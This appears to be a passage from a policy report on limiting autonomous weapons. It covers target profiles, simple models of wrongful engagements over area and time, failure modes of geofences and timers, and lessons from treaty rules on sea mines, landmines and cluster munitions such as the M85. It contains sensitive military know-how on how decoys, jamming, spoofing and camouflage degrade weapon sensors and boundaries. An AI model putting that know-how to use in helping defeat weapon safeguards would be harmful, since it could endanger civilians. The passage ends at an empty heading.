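These calculations treat the error rates as fixed, but an enemy will try to change them. The ICRC lists darkness, weather, electronic countermeasures and deception among the things that might affect a weapon's sensors and software. Partly for this reason, it considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. The ICRC and Article 36's discussion paper both base their argument on how sensors work. Neither provides measurements or indicates how much the error rate of any weapon in service would rise in fog, in snow or on terrain missing from its training images.

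If unfamiliar terrain tripled the false-match rate to 3%, only 14% of the matches in the town would be tanks, while the share in open country would still be 86%. Camouflaging the tanks could also make any given strike in the town more likely to hit a civilian vehicle. If camouflage cut the detection rate there to 60% and did nothing to civilian vehicles, the weapon would match 6 tanks and the same 20 civilian vehicles, so the share of matches that were tanks would fall from 32% to 23%.

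Decoys could cause many false matches even in the favourable case. If the enemy placed 30 dummy tanks in open country and the weapon matched them as readily as real ones, about three quarters of its matches would be wrong. The law of war permits decoys, and a strike on an inflatable tank in an empty field harms nobody. But it uses up an engagement and gives the enemy some influence over where the weapon strikes. For example, a transmitter that imitates a radar could draw a radar-hunting munition into a part of the search area where its user thought a strike unlikely. A second sensor makes deception harder. A heat sensor, for instance, could distinguish a real tank with a hot engine from an inflatable one, unless the enemy had fitted the decoy with a heater.

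The ICRC compares this with using guided bombs. A commander has to know whether a bomb steers by laser or by satellite signal, because smoke can block a laser and false signals can mislead a satellite receiver. The user of an autonomous weapon likewise has to know what its sensors measure and how an enemy might interfere with them. This is much easier to learn for a weapon that detects a radar frequency than for one that uses a trained classifier.

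### Military objectives by nature

Some objects are military objectives only because of their location, purpose or use. The ICRC's examples are a hill, a hotel that temporarily houses troops, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Objects that are military objectives by nature generally include weapons, military radars, tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships.

Besides having a more stable status, such objects are easier to tell apart from civilian ones. The ICRC contrasts two weapons. One responds to the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine, and a merchant ship is less likely to trigger it. The other is designed to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, but civilians may be fleeing in trucks of a similar shape.

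A weapon designed to attack trucks can go wrong in two ways. It may mistake something else for a truck, which better software could prevent. It may also attack a truck that matches its target profile but has gone back to carrying civilians. Better recognition would not prevent this, because the profile does not include how the truck is being used. Similarly, whether a bridge is a military target may depend on what the enemy intends to do with it. Under Additional Protocol I, objects normally used for civilian purposes are presumed civilian in case of doubt. A profile that treats every truck of a certain type as a target reverses this presumption.

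Armed forces could still attack trucks and bridges under this limit. A bridge does not move, so a commander who has judged it to be a lawful target can give a missile its coordinates. An operator can watch a truck through a drone's camera and approve the strike. But armed forces would lose the ability to send weapons after supply trucks where jamming cuts the radio link, which is also where users know least about the target. This loss would be a real military disadvantage.

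The "by nature" limit still does not give engineers a list of targets that they can copy into software. A pickup with a machine gun on the back is a civilian vehicle carrying a weapon, and a profile based on the vehicle would match thousands of other pickups. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, so users cannot tell from the type alone whose tank it is. Several armies have armoured ambulances, which the law protects, with the same hull as their troop carriers. Users would still have to find out what else in the area fits the profile. The ICRC itself says that weapons limited in this way pose some risk, though a lower one.

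### Targets that lose their military status

If a mine blows off a tank's track and the crew climbs out and stands beside it with raised hands, their surrender legally protects them. But the tank's shape has hardly changed, so it would still match the target profile of a munition launched half an hour earlier, and the warhead would probably kill the crew.

Whether the tank itself is still a military objective depends on its condition. Destroying it might still offer a definite military advantage if the enemy could tow it away and repair it, but not if it has burnt out, in which case it is no longer a military objective. Under the legal definition, an object must contribute to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage. A tank's military nature meets only the first requirement. The ICRC expects users to make sure that both are met at the moment of the strike.

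The crew's position is more troubling because the proportionality rule, as the ICRC sets it out, weighs expected harm to civilians and does not plainly cover soldiers surrendering beside a tank. They are protected by the ban on attacking soldiers who surrender, but the attacker could argue that the weapon attacked only the tank. The ICRC warns that using anti-personnel weapons that cannot detect surrender could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A swarm that struck every tank in an area, including those already out of action, would raise a similar concern even if none of its target profiles represented a person.

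Choosing a signature that reflects what the target is doing, and that ends when the activity does, can reduce this problem. A radar that has switched off no longer matches a profile of radio emissions, and a missile that has fallen into the sea is no longer approaching the ship. A wreck can keep its shape for years, so it may still match a profile based on shape. Engine heat is a less dependable signature of activity, because a working tank cools when parked and a newly disabled one stays hot while its crew surrenders.

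Designers could also add a profile of things that should cancel a strike, such as a medical emblem. Article 36 objects that civilians would then have to display something the weapon can detect, although the law presumes that they are civilians. The profile could also encourage misuse of the emblems, because if soldiers learned that a red cross stopped certain weapons, some would have a reason to paint one on a tank. And the weapon might fail to detect a genuine emblem covered by mud or snow.

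These are strong reasons not to accept such a feature in exchange for a broader target profile. They are weaker reasons not to add it to a weapon that already attacks only tanks, because an ambulance crew whose emblem goes undetected would be no worse off than without the feature. The feature would still create a temptation to misuse the emblem.

### Crewed vehicles

A weapon that attacks tanks will usually kill their crews, so a rule against targeting people has to specify whether it concerns what triggers the weapon or whom the strike is likely to kill.

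Those who would permit attacks on crewed vehicles can point to existing law, under which a tank is a lawful target and so are its crew until they surrender or become unable to fight. The tank's target profile also contains nothing about the crew, and *Target Profiles* separates the objection to reducing people to data points from an objection to all harm that a weapon causes. An engineer can also check whether a profile describes a vehicle or a person, but may have no way to make the weapon detect whether a vehicle is occupied. Some armed forces make the same distinction between vehicles and people. According to Article 36's *Targeting people*, a 2019 policy note by Maya Brehm, a German army position paper of October 2019 raised particular concerns about autonomous weapons intended primarily for use against people. The paper excluded from this group weapons intended primarily for use against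 projectiles, aircraft, tanks or ships.

The case against distinguishing between objects and people as targets is that an attack on a vehicle can still kill its crew. Brehm, in a note arguing for a ban on targeting people, writes that killing should be intentional and done for a reason. When a munition selects a tank by itself, nobody considers whether to spare the crew. Brehm accepts that many of the note's objections also apply to weapons aimed at objects, but allows that such weapons may be justifiable in limited circumstances, which Brehm says nobody has yet defined.

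Taken strictly, the moral objection would also apply to artillery, since gunners kill soldiers they have never considered as individuals. But gunners at least decide to fire at a particular place for a particular reason, whereas the user of the munition has approved only a type of vehicle. The objection is therefore weaker for a tank attacked in a known battle than for any tank that might appear in a large area over many hours. The problem of surrender applies to any crewed vehicle, whether or not one accepts the moral objection.

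Drafters can define the permitted targets in several ways. The table compares their effects on three target profiles: a crewed tank, a truck carrying soldiers, and a rifle someone is holding.

| Rule | Crewed tank | Truck carrying soldiers | Rifle in someone's hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profiles that represent people | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Only military objectives by nature | Allowed | Barred | Arguably allowed |
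| Both of these rules, as the ICRC proposes | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| No weapons intended primarily for use against people | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on the stated purpose |
| Only uncrewed objects | Barred | Barred | Barred |

In August 2026 the ICRC asked for two clauses, one against target profiles that represent people and one restricting targets to military objectives by nature. The example of a rifle shows why it asked for both. A rifle is arguably a military objective by nature, but a munition that homes in on rifles in practice homes in on people. The clause on people would cover that munition because it applies to any profile that "otherwise represents" a person. On its own, that clause would still let an army target the trucks or motorcycles that people use, which the restriction to military objectives by nature would prevent. Article 36 read the GGE's earlier restriction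 as an attempt to deal with weapons that target people, and wanted states to examine those weapons in more depth and write more effective rules.

A test based on a weapon's primary purpose is easier to evade, because a manufacturer can market the same munition for use against both vehicles and people. In its policy note, Article 36 criticises the German paper for leaving out weapons with several purposes. Allowing autonomous weapons to attack only uncrewed objects would answer the moral objection most fully, but it would bar most autonomous attacks on tanks and warships, and probably many on radars, since people often work beside radars. The armed forces that rely on such weapons would be unlikely to accept this rule.

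According to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript of the GGE's final session, Bangladesh proposed a different principle, that human control should extend to the choice of specific targets and not just the category. The debate was about which weapons the report should cover, not which targets it should permit. As a rule on targets, the principle would prevent a munition from choosing among all the tanks in its area, but it would also stop a ship's gun from defending against missiles, because nobody can select each one in time.

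In another recorded UN session, Norway gave one enemy vehicle with a known licence plate as an example of a specific target. However, Ireland warned that the operator's assessment of a target or group of targets becomes less reliable as the weapon operates for longer and over a wider area.

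## Limiting time, area and number of attacks

A narrow target profile makes a mistake less likely each time a weapon examines an object. The number of objects it examines depends on how large an area it searches and for how long. A cap on engagements limits how many mistakes can end in a strike.

### Why a judgement made at activation becomes outdated

The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge an attack when activating the weapon, so Boulanin and colleagues consider it fundamental to the attack's lawfulness that the user's assumptions about the target and its surroundings remain valid. Some of those assumptions date from before activation, when engineers and planners chose the weapon's settings. More time passes between activation and the strike, and by then a family may have moved into a house next to a targeted radar.

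The ICRC warns that such changes become larger and more likely as the area grows, the operation lengthens and the situation becomes more fluid. It expects commanders to keep collecting information until launch and, where feasible, during the attack. A commander learns much more about who uses a crossroads by watching it for an hour than by spreading that hour over a whole district.

Limits also define the attack that the commander is judging. The ICRC treats each object that the weapon selects and engages as a separate attack. Some states prefer to weigh military advantage across an attack as a whole, but the ICRC argues that even then the attack must be a finite event with defined limits. A weapon with no boundary and no end time is closer to a standing order to strike whatever fits the profile, and nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm of such an order against a concrete advantage.

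### A simple model of exposure

A model with invented figures shows how strongly area and time affect the risk. Let r be the number of protected objects, such as civilian vehicles, that appear per square kilometre per hour. Let A be the area in square kilometres, h the hours of operation and f the false-match probability for each object. The expected number of wrongful engagements is:

W = r × A × h × f

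If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−W), where e is about 2.718. For example, r might be 0.2, meaning that one vehicle appears in each square kilometre every five hours, and f might be 1%. A weapon that searches 25 square kilometres for six hours will then examine about 30 vehicles, so W is 0.2 × 25 × 6 × 0.01 = 0.3.

| Area | Time | Expected wrongful engagements | Chance of at least one |
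|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km² | 6 hours | 0.3 | 26% |
| 5 km² | 6 hours | 0.06 | 6% |
| 25 km² | Half an hour | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 5 km² | Half an hour | 0.005 | 0.5% |

Expected errors scale with area multiplied by time, so cutting the area by a factor of 5 and the time by a factor of 12 reduces them by a factor of 60. But these figures are for one weapon. An army that launches 100 munitions on the smallest mission would average 0.5 wrongful engagements in total, with a 39% chance of at least one.

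The model leaves out objects that were already in the area at activation. If each square kilometre holds two parked civilian vehicles, the smallest mission exposes ten of them at once, and the chance of a wrongful engagement rises from 0.5% to about 10%. A shorter search would hardly reduce the risk to these vehicles, but a smaller area, a different place or a better target profile would reduce it.

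It also assumes that the weapon examines each object once, but a circling munition may pass over the same lorry many times. If each pass had an independent 1% chance of error, ten passes would raise the chance for each lorry to nearly 10%, and the largest mission would almost certainly include at least one error. If the error came from the lorry's shape, and the software judged it the same way every time, repeated passes would not raise the chance at all. Real sensors probably fall between these two cases, and only testing can show where.

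The assumption about area is also too simple. A munition's camera covers only part of the search area at any moment, so doubling the area may not double the number of vehicles it examines, although the commander has to know about twice as much ground. An average rate also may not show that there is a busy road or a village inside the boundary.

Finally, the formula counts only false matches. Attacking a correctly identified tank can still be unlawful if a bus has stopped beside it, and the chance of that also grows with time.

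### What a cap on engagements adds

A cap on engagements does little to prevent the first mistake, but it can stop the weapon from repeating it. Suppose the 30 civilian vehicles in the largest mission travel in three columns of ten, all of the same model, and the software falsely matches either every vehicle in a column or none. The chance of any error falls to about 3%, but the expected number of wrongful engagements is still 0.3 because each error now involves ten vehicles. A cap of one engagement would reduce the expected number to 0.03.

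The effect of a single-shot limit depends on whether real targets are present. If the weapon would also make an average of three correct matches during the largest mission, its one strike has about a 9% chance of hitting something protected, because a real target will usually use up the munition first. If the real targets have left, the chance returns to 26%. A time limit therefore matters most when the weapon is finding no real targets, which is also when a commander may be most tempted to let the search continue.

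A munition that destroys itself in the attack is physically limited to one attack. A drone that carries several missiles needs a software counter to limit its attacks, and a swarm needs a counter shared by all its members. If jamming cuts the links between members, each may act as though none of the others had fired. Designers can avoid this by giving each member its own allowance of attacks before launch, though this leaves some allowances unused.

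Drafters would have to specify what a cap on attacks counts. A limit of one engagement per weapon does not restrict the total number of attacks if an army may launch fifty single-use munitions together, so the ICRC writes of limiting strikes "in a single operation". An armed drone that fires at an interceptor has used force, so drafters would also have to decide whether shots fired in self-defence count. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye told the GGE that a weapon may perform autonomous functions, including self-protection, within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier, but it did not say whether shots fired in self-protection should count towards a cap.

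Norway wanted the cap on the number of attacks restored to the GGE's text, though it accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" already covers it. The ICRC denied that the cap was redundant. The ICRC has the stronger argument, because an army can limit area and duration and still send a weapon able to repeat one error ten times.

### How boundaries and timers work, and how they break

To enforce a geographic boundary, an engineer stores its coordinates in the weapon, and the navigation computer compares them with its estimate of the weapon's position. The software has to check the target's position too. Otherwise a munition circling just inside the boundary could dive on a vehicle just outside it.

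Most estimates of a weapon's position rely on satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the signals and spoofing replaces them with false ones, so a weapon over a town might calculate that it was still over the neighbouring fields.

A short time limit also makes the area limit more reliable. Without satellite signals, an aircraft can estimate its position from its own accelerations and turns, but the errors accumulate. If the error grows by one kilometre per hour, a weapon assigned a square of 25 square kilometres, with sides of 5 kilometres, could be searching entirely outside it after six hours. After half an hour, the error would be only 500 metres.

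Designers have to choose what the weapon does when it can no longer determine its location. If it stops attacking, an enemy with a jammer can easily defend against it. If it continues, the boundary no longer limits its attacks in the conditions where an enemy is most likely to interfere. The GGE's December 2025 draft recommended "a defined perimeter" without addressing this choice.

Timers look simpler, and drift hardly matters because an ordinary quartz clock gains or loses only a few seconds a day. Resets are a bigger problem, because a timer that restarts after a power failure could give the weapon a second full search period. A spoofer might also turn back a clock that takes its time from satellites. A separate counter that can only count down, and that disarms the weapon if the counter loses power, would deal with both faults.

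A time limit meant to keep the legal judgement fresh should run from the last time someone checked the area. If a munition flies for two hours and its thirty-minute limit starts on arrival, the commander's information may be two and a half hours old when it strikes, even if the timer works correctly.

Fuel or battery capacity limits how long a munition can fly, even if its software fails. But manufacturers size the tank or battery for the longest mission, so a munition sent to a nearby area may have enough left to search for hours. After it runs out and comes down, its warhead remains dangerous unless it self-deactivates.

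A geographic limit can fail even when every component works, because conditions on the ground can change after the boundary is set. A boundary drawn along the front line at dawn may contain the attacker's own soldiers by noon, or residents returning to a village after the fighting has moved on. Unless someone can send the weapon a new boundary, only a short mission protects against this.

### Areas without civilians

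Removing civilians from the area would bring r close to zero, and the other limits would then matter much less. The ICRC's wording of this condition has become stricter since March 2024, when its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* proposed limits on location, time and situation "to avoid concentrations of civilians or civilian objects", a phrase modelled on existing treaties. The ICRC now wants to confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

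An army could satisfy the 2024 wording by staying away from towns and refugee columns. But the newer wording, read literally, would rule out most inhabited land, because barns, bridges and power lines are civilian objects unless they have become military objectives. To make the rule workable, drafters would have to specify whether it applies to the whole search area or only to places where a strike could do damage.

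The ICRC does not specify who must determine that civilians are absent, so the task would fall to those who plan or decide on the attack, using all the information reasonably available to them. They might use drone footage, patrols or reports from local officials, but none of these is conclusive. Drone footage does not show people sheltering in a cellar. Residents may also stay despite an evacuation order, and they remain protected if they do. Requiring that civilians be absent could even give an army a reason to declare an area empty, or to force people out of it, so that it could use its weapons there.

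Even an area correctly found to be empty of protected objects may not stay empty for long. If protected objects arrive at a rate of r per square kilometre per hour, the chance that an empty area of A square kilometres is still empty after h hours is e^(−r × A × h). With the earlier figure of 0.2 for r, an area of 5 square kilometres has a 61% chance of remaining empty for half an hour. A commander who wanted 95% confidence that it was still empty would have about three minutes. In a remote area where r is 0.001, the commander would have about two hours at the same confidence, even over 25 square kilometres.

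The condition is therefore realistic where few people come or where the user controls access, such as at a fenced military site. On an open battlefield it depends on continuous surveillance, and an army capable of that may also be able to have a person approve each strike.

### What tight limits cost

Limits on area and time reduce successful attacks as well as mistakes. Suppose real targets appear at a rate of 0.01 per square kilometre per hour and the weapon detects 95% of them. The largest mission in the table would make 1.4 correct matches on average, with a 76% chance of at least one. The smallest would have a 2% chance of making a correct match. The ratio of wrongful to correct matches is about one to five in both missions. An army that flew 60 small missions instead of the large one would run the same total risk of wrongful matches.

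Tight limits therefore help mainly because they make someone decide again, using newer information, whether and where to search. An army that renews the same mission 60 times without looking at the area accepts the military disadvantage of the limits and gets almost none of the benefit.

Limits on time and area hinder an attacker less when the attacker knows more about the target's location. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched drones from trucks near Russian air bases and struck parked bombers. The SBU said that some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes to designated targets. If people designated each aircraft, the drones were not autonomous weapons as defined here. However, a weapon that selected among the bombers itself could also have worked within limits of a few square kilometres and a few minutes, because bombers on an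 airfield are easy to locate and do not move much.

Tight limits are less suited to weapons that search for mobile targets. In the same month, Ukraine's military intelligence described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. It thought the drone navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, which would make satellite jamming less effective. A weapon like this is useful when its user does not know exactly where the targets are and may have no radio link to it, so limiting it to a small area for half an hour would remove much of its usefulness.

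A time limit makes radar-hunting munitions even less effective, because part of their purpose is to keep enemy radars switched off. If a radar crew knows that each munition stops after thirty minutes, it can wait until then to switch the radar back on. The attacker could send a new munition every half hour, which costs more but gives a commander a regular chance to check the area.

### Fixed numbers or limits set for each mission

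In May 2023 the GGE concluded that states should limit the duration and scope of these weapons' operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. Three years of drafting produced no numerical limit on either, and the ICRC did not ask for one in its August 2026 paper.

At the GGE's final session, several states opposed even the general wording. According to the United Nations transcript, China wanted to delete it, arguing that different battlefields call for different ways of complying with the law. The United Arab Emirates supported the measures but did not want them to become a constant set of criteria. The United States asked for a reference to adjusting the time or place of an attack, since changing when or where an attack happens can protect civilians better than shortening it. For example, a force could attack a depot at night, when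 its civilian workers are at home.

The model supports part of this objection. A treaty that capped every search at half an hour would permit a half-hour search of 5 square kilometres in a town where ten civilian vehicles appear per square kilometre per hour, with a 22% chance of a wrongful engagement. It would forbid a six-hour search of 25 square kilometres of empty sea, where r might be 0.001 and the chance about 0.15%. It would also ban a ship's gun that may stay switched on for days but fires only at objects closing on the ship. Commanders might also come to treat the maximum as the normal setting.

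Limits set for each mission avoid these results but are easy to loosen. Sri Lanka warned the GGE that armed forces could cite the operational context to lower the threshold for control, and wanted core parameters to be mandatory baselines. A fixed maximum is harder to loosen, and an investigator can compare it with what happened.

Some limits are better suited to fixed numbers than others. The ICRC cites the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which exempts certain weapons from its ban only if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions. An inspector can open such a weapon and count the submunitions. A maximum number of engagements could work in a similar way for a drone that carries a fixed number of missiles, but the right limit on hours of operation depends on who else is in the area.

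States could combine the two approaches. Each could set maximum times and areas for a given weapon in a given environment, low for towns and higher for open sea, and require commanders to choose and record tighter limits for each mission. Norway's idea of reauthorisation after a set number of attacks could also apply after a set number of hours or square kilometres. The maximums would still be partly arbitrary, as speed limits are, and states would probably disagree about them. Recording the mission limits should be less controversial, because users already choose these settings before launch and writing them down would add little work.

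## Design rules that older treaties set for mines and submunitions

The GGE has never set a figure for how long an autonomous weapon may operate, but older treaties set figures for simpler weapons that their targets trigger. States agreed on a one-hour limit for drifting sea mines in 1907, maximum failure rates for some landmines in 1996, and a checklist of design features for certain artillery and air-dropped munitions in 2008. The record of these rules gives some idea of whether states meet design obligations in wartime, and whether outsiders can tell if they have.

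### Sea mines and the one-hour rule

The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 covers automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. A drifting mine can sink a neutral merchant ship as easily as an enemy cruiser. Article I therefore bans unanchored contact mines unless they are built to become harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases ...". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed. In today's terms, the first rule sets a timer that starts when human control ends, the second limits the weapon's location, and the third limits the weapon to one attack.

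The drafters weakened the rules in two ways. Countries whose mines did not yet meet the standard had to convert them only "as soon as possible", with no deadline, and the convention applied only if every country fighting in a war had joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII* reports that this second condition has never strictly held in any war since. It adds that the convention effectively leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without touching it, but concludes that the convention still shaped the customary law on sea mines, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

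### Landmines that have to stop working

The CCW set its own numerical limits in *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), known as Amended Protocol II. A United Nations status record, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, lists 107 parties. The strictest rules cover anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter. Manufacturers must design and build them so that "no more than 10% of activated mines" fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up feature so that no more than one activated mine in a thousand still works after 120 days.

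Self-destruction depends on a mechanism working, usually a timer that fires the mine's own charge. The back-up, self-deactivation, relies on what the protocol calls "the irreversible exhaustion of a component", such as a battery without which the mine cannot fire. The battery runs down even if the timer jams. If 100 mines out of 1,000 are still live after a month, the back-up has to disable at least 99 of them by day 120.

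Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same figures unless the army fences, marks and guards the area and clears the mines before leaving. An army can thus choose between self-limiting mines and human supervision. But if an enemy attack drives the army off, the protocol no longer requires it to guard the minefield, and long-lived mines may then have neither safeguard.

The rule for anti-vehicle mines is much looser. Article 6 bans scattering them from a distance unless, "to the extent feasible", they can destroy or neutralise themselves and have a back-up self-deactivation feature. It sets no percentage or number of days. The back-up must deactivate the mine when it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was placed", and in practice the army that placed it will judge when that is. Anti-vehicle mines laid by hand need no self-destruction mechanism.

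The strict figures therefore apply to mines that target people, a kind of weapon that many current proposals would ban. Mines that target vehicles are closer to what those proposals would permit, and states accepted only a qualified duty for them. The American position on deactivation in the GGE closely resembles that duty.

A state could delay compliance with even the strict figures for mines it had already produced, for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force in December 1998. Belarus cited this clause in a March 2004 declaration, which is reproduced in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

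### The M85 in tests and in Lebanon

The protocol does not specify how to test for failure rates, although the reliability of a measured rate depends on the test. The dispute over the M85, an Israeli bomblet, showed how much the choice of test can matter.

Cluster munitions open in the air and scatter smaller explosives, or submunitions, some of which fail to explode and lie on the ground as duds. In 2007, states negotiating a ban on these weapons argued over whether to exempt submunitions that had a self-destruct mechanism or a failure rate below 1%. The M85 submunition was widely regarded as the best of its kind. It weighs just under 300 grams, and one type of artillery shell carries 49 of them. British forces fired about 100,000 M85s in Iraq in 2003, assuming that 0.74% would fail.

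King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, compared such claims with what clearance teams were finding in southern Lebanon, where Israel had used the bomblet in 2006. Israel had not released its firing data, so they used debris to work out how many bomblets had been fired. Each shell held 49 bomblets and, if it opened normally, left an empty casing and a base part on the ground. At four of the six sites they examined in detail, a specially trained team also searched on and below the surface. The evidence was good enough to calculate a firm failure rate at three sites.

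| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | 4 at most | 196 at most | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The sample is small and biased towards high failure rates, because clearance organisations reported only places where they had found duds. At another M85 site, a different clearance group estimated a rate of 1.5 to 3% after a first check, though it expected to find more duds in a full search. Even so, a 1% failure rate would have left about four duds from the eight shells in the sample, and the teams found 42. The study left out shells that had hit the ground unopened or opened too low. Three such shells had left another 43 duds at CBU 601 Alpha, and including them would raise the rate there to 25%.

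The M85 bomblet had done far better in trials. In 2006, Norway fired 9,408 M85s onto flat, hard gravel and found 104 duds, a rate of 1.11%. The main fuze, which works on impact, rarely fails on such ground, so the self-destruct mechanism came into play only 35 times. It failed in nine of them. Without the mechanism, the dud rate would have been 1.38%. The trial was therefore a poor test of the feature that was supposed to justify an exemption.

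Impact fuzes would have failed more often on soft ground, leaving more bomblets for the self-destruct mechanism to destroy. If the impact fuze failed in a hypothetical 20% of armed bomblets, and the self-destruct mechanism worked three times out of four, 5% of all armed bomblets would still be duds.

The M85's two fuzes also share a detonator and an arming mechanism, so a single fault can disable both. The spin of the shell and the drag of a ribbon release a small slide, which moves across to arm the bomblet. The same movement starts a 15-second delay, meant to explode any bomblet that has not gone off on landing. If the slide jams, perhaps because a neighbouring bomblet dented the fuze on the way out of the shell, neither the impact fuze nor the delay can work. About half the duds in Lebanon from shells that had opened normally were fully armed, so both mechanisms had failed.

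Some manufacturers and states counted only armed duds as hazardous, which could make the figures look even better. One claim on this basis put the M85's rate at 0.06%. Norwegian researchers then put 133 unarmed duds of two types into cement mixers to imitate rough handling, and 32 exploded. The limits in Amended Protocol II may have a similar gap. They cover only "activated" mines and depend on whether those mines still function as mines, so a mine that never armed properly is not counted, even though it may still endanger a farmer who digs it up.

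The M85 did perform better than the older American bomblets used in the same war, although King and colleagues could not establish how much of the improvement came from self-destruction. They also cite a 2003 Human Rights Watch report, which found that British forces used the M85 less carefully because they had been promised few duds. A commander who trusts an optimistic dud rate from testing will underestimate civilian harm when judging whether an attack is proportionate.

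### The exemption for sensor-fuzed munitions

The treaty that came out of those negotiations, the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), contains no failure rate. It bans cluster munitions and then, in Article 2(2)(c), leaves out of the definition any munition that has all of the following features:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
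- Each is "designed to detect and engage a single target object".
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The weapons that benefit are autonomous weapons as this report uses the term. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) describes how they work. An artillery shell releases two submunitions high above the target area. Each falls on a parachute or small wings, spinning so that its sensors sweep the ground in a narrowing spiral. The Swedish-French BONUS Mk II measures the heat and three-dimensional shape of objects and ignores those that are too high, too low or too wide. If an object fits the profile, the warhead fires a metal slug down through its roof; otherwise, the submunition destroys itself.

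Jenzen-Jones applied the treaty's definition to five such munitions and discussed a sixth. The M85 shell is included in the table for comparison.

| Munition | Submunitions | Weight of each | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell with M85s | 49 | 0.3 kg | No |
| US Sensor-Fuzed Weapon (bomb) | 40 | 3.4 kg | No |
| Russian RBK-500 SPBE-D (bomb) | 15 | 17 kg | No |
| Russian 9M55K1 (rocket), same submunition | 5 | 17 kg | Yes |
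| US SADARM (shell) | 2 | 13.6 kg | Yes |
| German SMArt 155 (shell) | 2 | 6–7 kg | Yes |
| BONUS (shell) | 2 | 6.5 kg | Yes |

The Russian submunition can fall within or outside the limits, depending on how many are carried in one munition. Critics whom Jenzen-Jones cites call the limits on number and weight arbitrary, since neither by itself makes a submunition more accurate or less likely to fail. Limiting the number may also force an army to fire more munitions to get the same effect.

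The limit on the number of submunitions is easier to defend as a cap on the damage from those that fail to explode. At a 10% failure rate, a shell with 49 bomblets leaves about five duds, while a shell with two submunitions leaves an average of one dud for every five shells fired. The weight limit rules out the small bomblets that a child could pick up most easily.

The exemption is weakest on target recognition. A submunition must be able to detect and engage a single object, but the convention does not require it to tell an armoured vehicle from a bus. Jenzen-Jones reports that most existing models have only a limited ability to distinguish military from civilian vehicles, though newer ones do better. The convention also sets no limit on how long or how widely a submunition may search. For now, the search is limited because submunitions scan only as they fall. A BONUS submunition, for example,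 scans 32,000 square metres in less than four seconds. A carrier that released nine five-kilogram drones, each able to circle for hours, would appear to qualify for the exemption if the drones had the required electronics and each attacked a single target.

There is little combat evidence on these weapons. US forces fired 108 SADARM shells in Iraq in 2003 and credited them with destroying 48 vehicles, which leaves most of the 216 submunitions unaccounted for. Some will have destroyed themselves as designed, but at least one did not explode, and a Human Rights Watch researcher photographed it on the ground. An American airman who had called in Sensor-Fuzed Weapons in the same campaign said they had a "zero dud rate". Jenzen-Jones considers this clearly wrong given the evidence from actual use, but reports that bomb-disposal experts rate these submunitions as far safer than ordinary ones.

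### Reports, questions and withdrawals

None of these treaties provides for weapon inspections, and the 1907 convention does not require reports. Parties to Amended Protocol II must report by 31 March each year on "any of the following matters", a list that includes the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements. A state could read "any" as permission to report on mine clearance and leave out its failure rates. The UN's Geneva office keeps the reports since 2006 in its *CCW Amended Protocol II Database*. If one party doubts another's compliance, the protocol requires them to consult.

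The cluster munition treaty is more demanding. Each party has 180 days to declare its cluster munitions by type and quantity, with technical details and, if possible, lot numbers, and must then update the declaration every year. Any party can formally ask another for clarification, and the other party has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the party that asked can take the matter to a meeting of all the parties, which may suggest further steps. But reporting was "sporadic" in 2023, when eight countries had still not filed a first report, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2023* (2023). Campaigners do much of the checking. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) describes the Monitor as the "de facto monitoring regime" for this treaty and the one banning anti-personnel mines.

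But the declarations cover only cluster munitions, and a munition that meets Article 2(2)(c) is by definition not one. A state that decides its sensor-fuzed shell is exempt therefore does not have to report the shell or explain the decision. Outsiders who obtain a shell can count and weigh its submunitions, but the electronics are harder to check. Jenzen-Jones, for example, could not confirm that the later Russian submunitions have the self-deactivating feature the exemption requires.

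States can also leave these treaties. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it was leaving the cluster munition treaty, and it left in March 2025 after the required six months. If it had been at war when the six months ended, it would have remained bound for longer. In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five remain parties to Amended Protocol II, so any new anti-personnel mines they lay outside guarded minefields must meet its 30-day and 120-day limits.

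The withdrawals have revived the old argument about self-destruction. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines, published the M85 study. Its *Notice of Re-release* (2025) cites Lithuania's notification as an example of claims that better safety mechanisms have reduced the humanitarian problem. The notice states that no submunition on the market or in development changes the study's main conclusions, and it recommends sensor-fuzed weapons among the alternatives. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports that the convention still had 124 member countries in September 2026 and that civilian casualties from cluster munitions had risen.

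### What carries over to software

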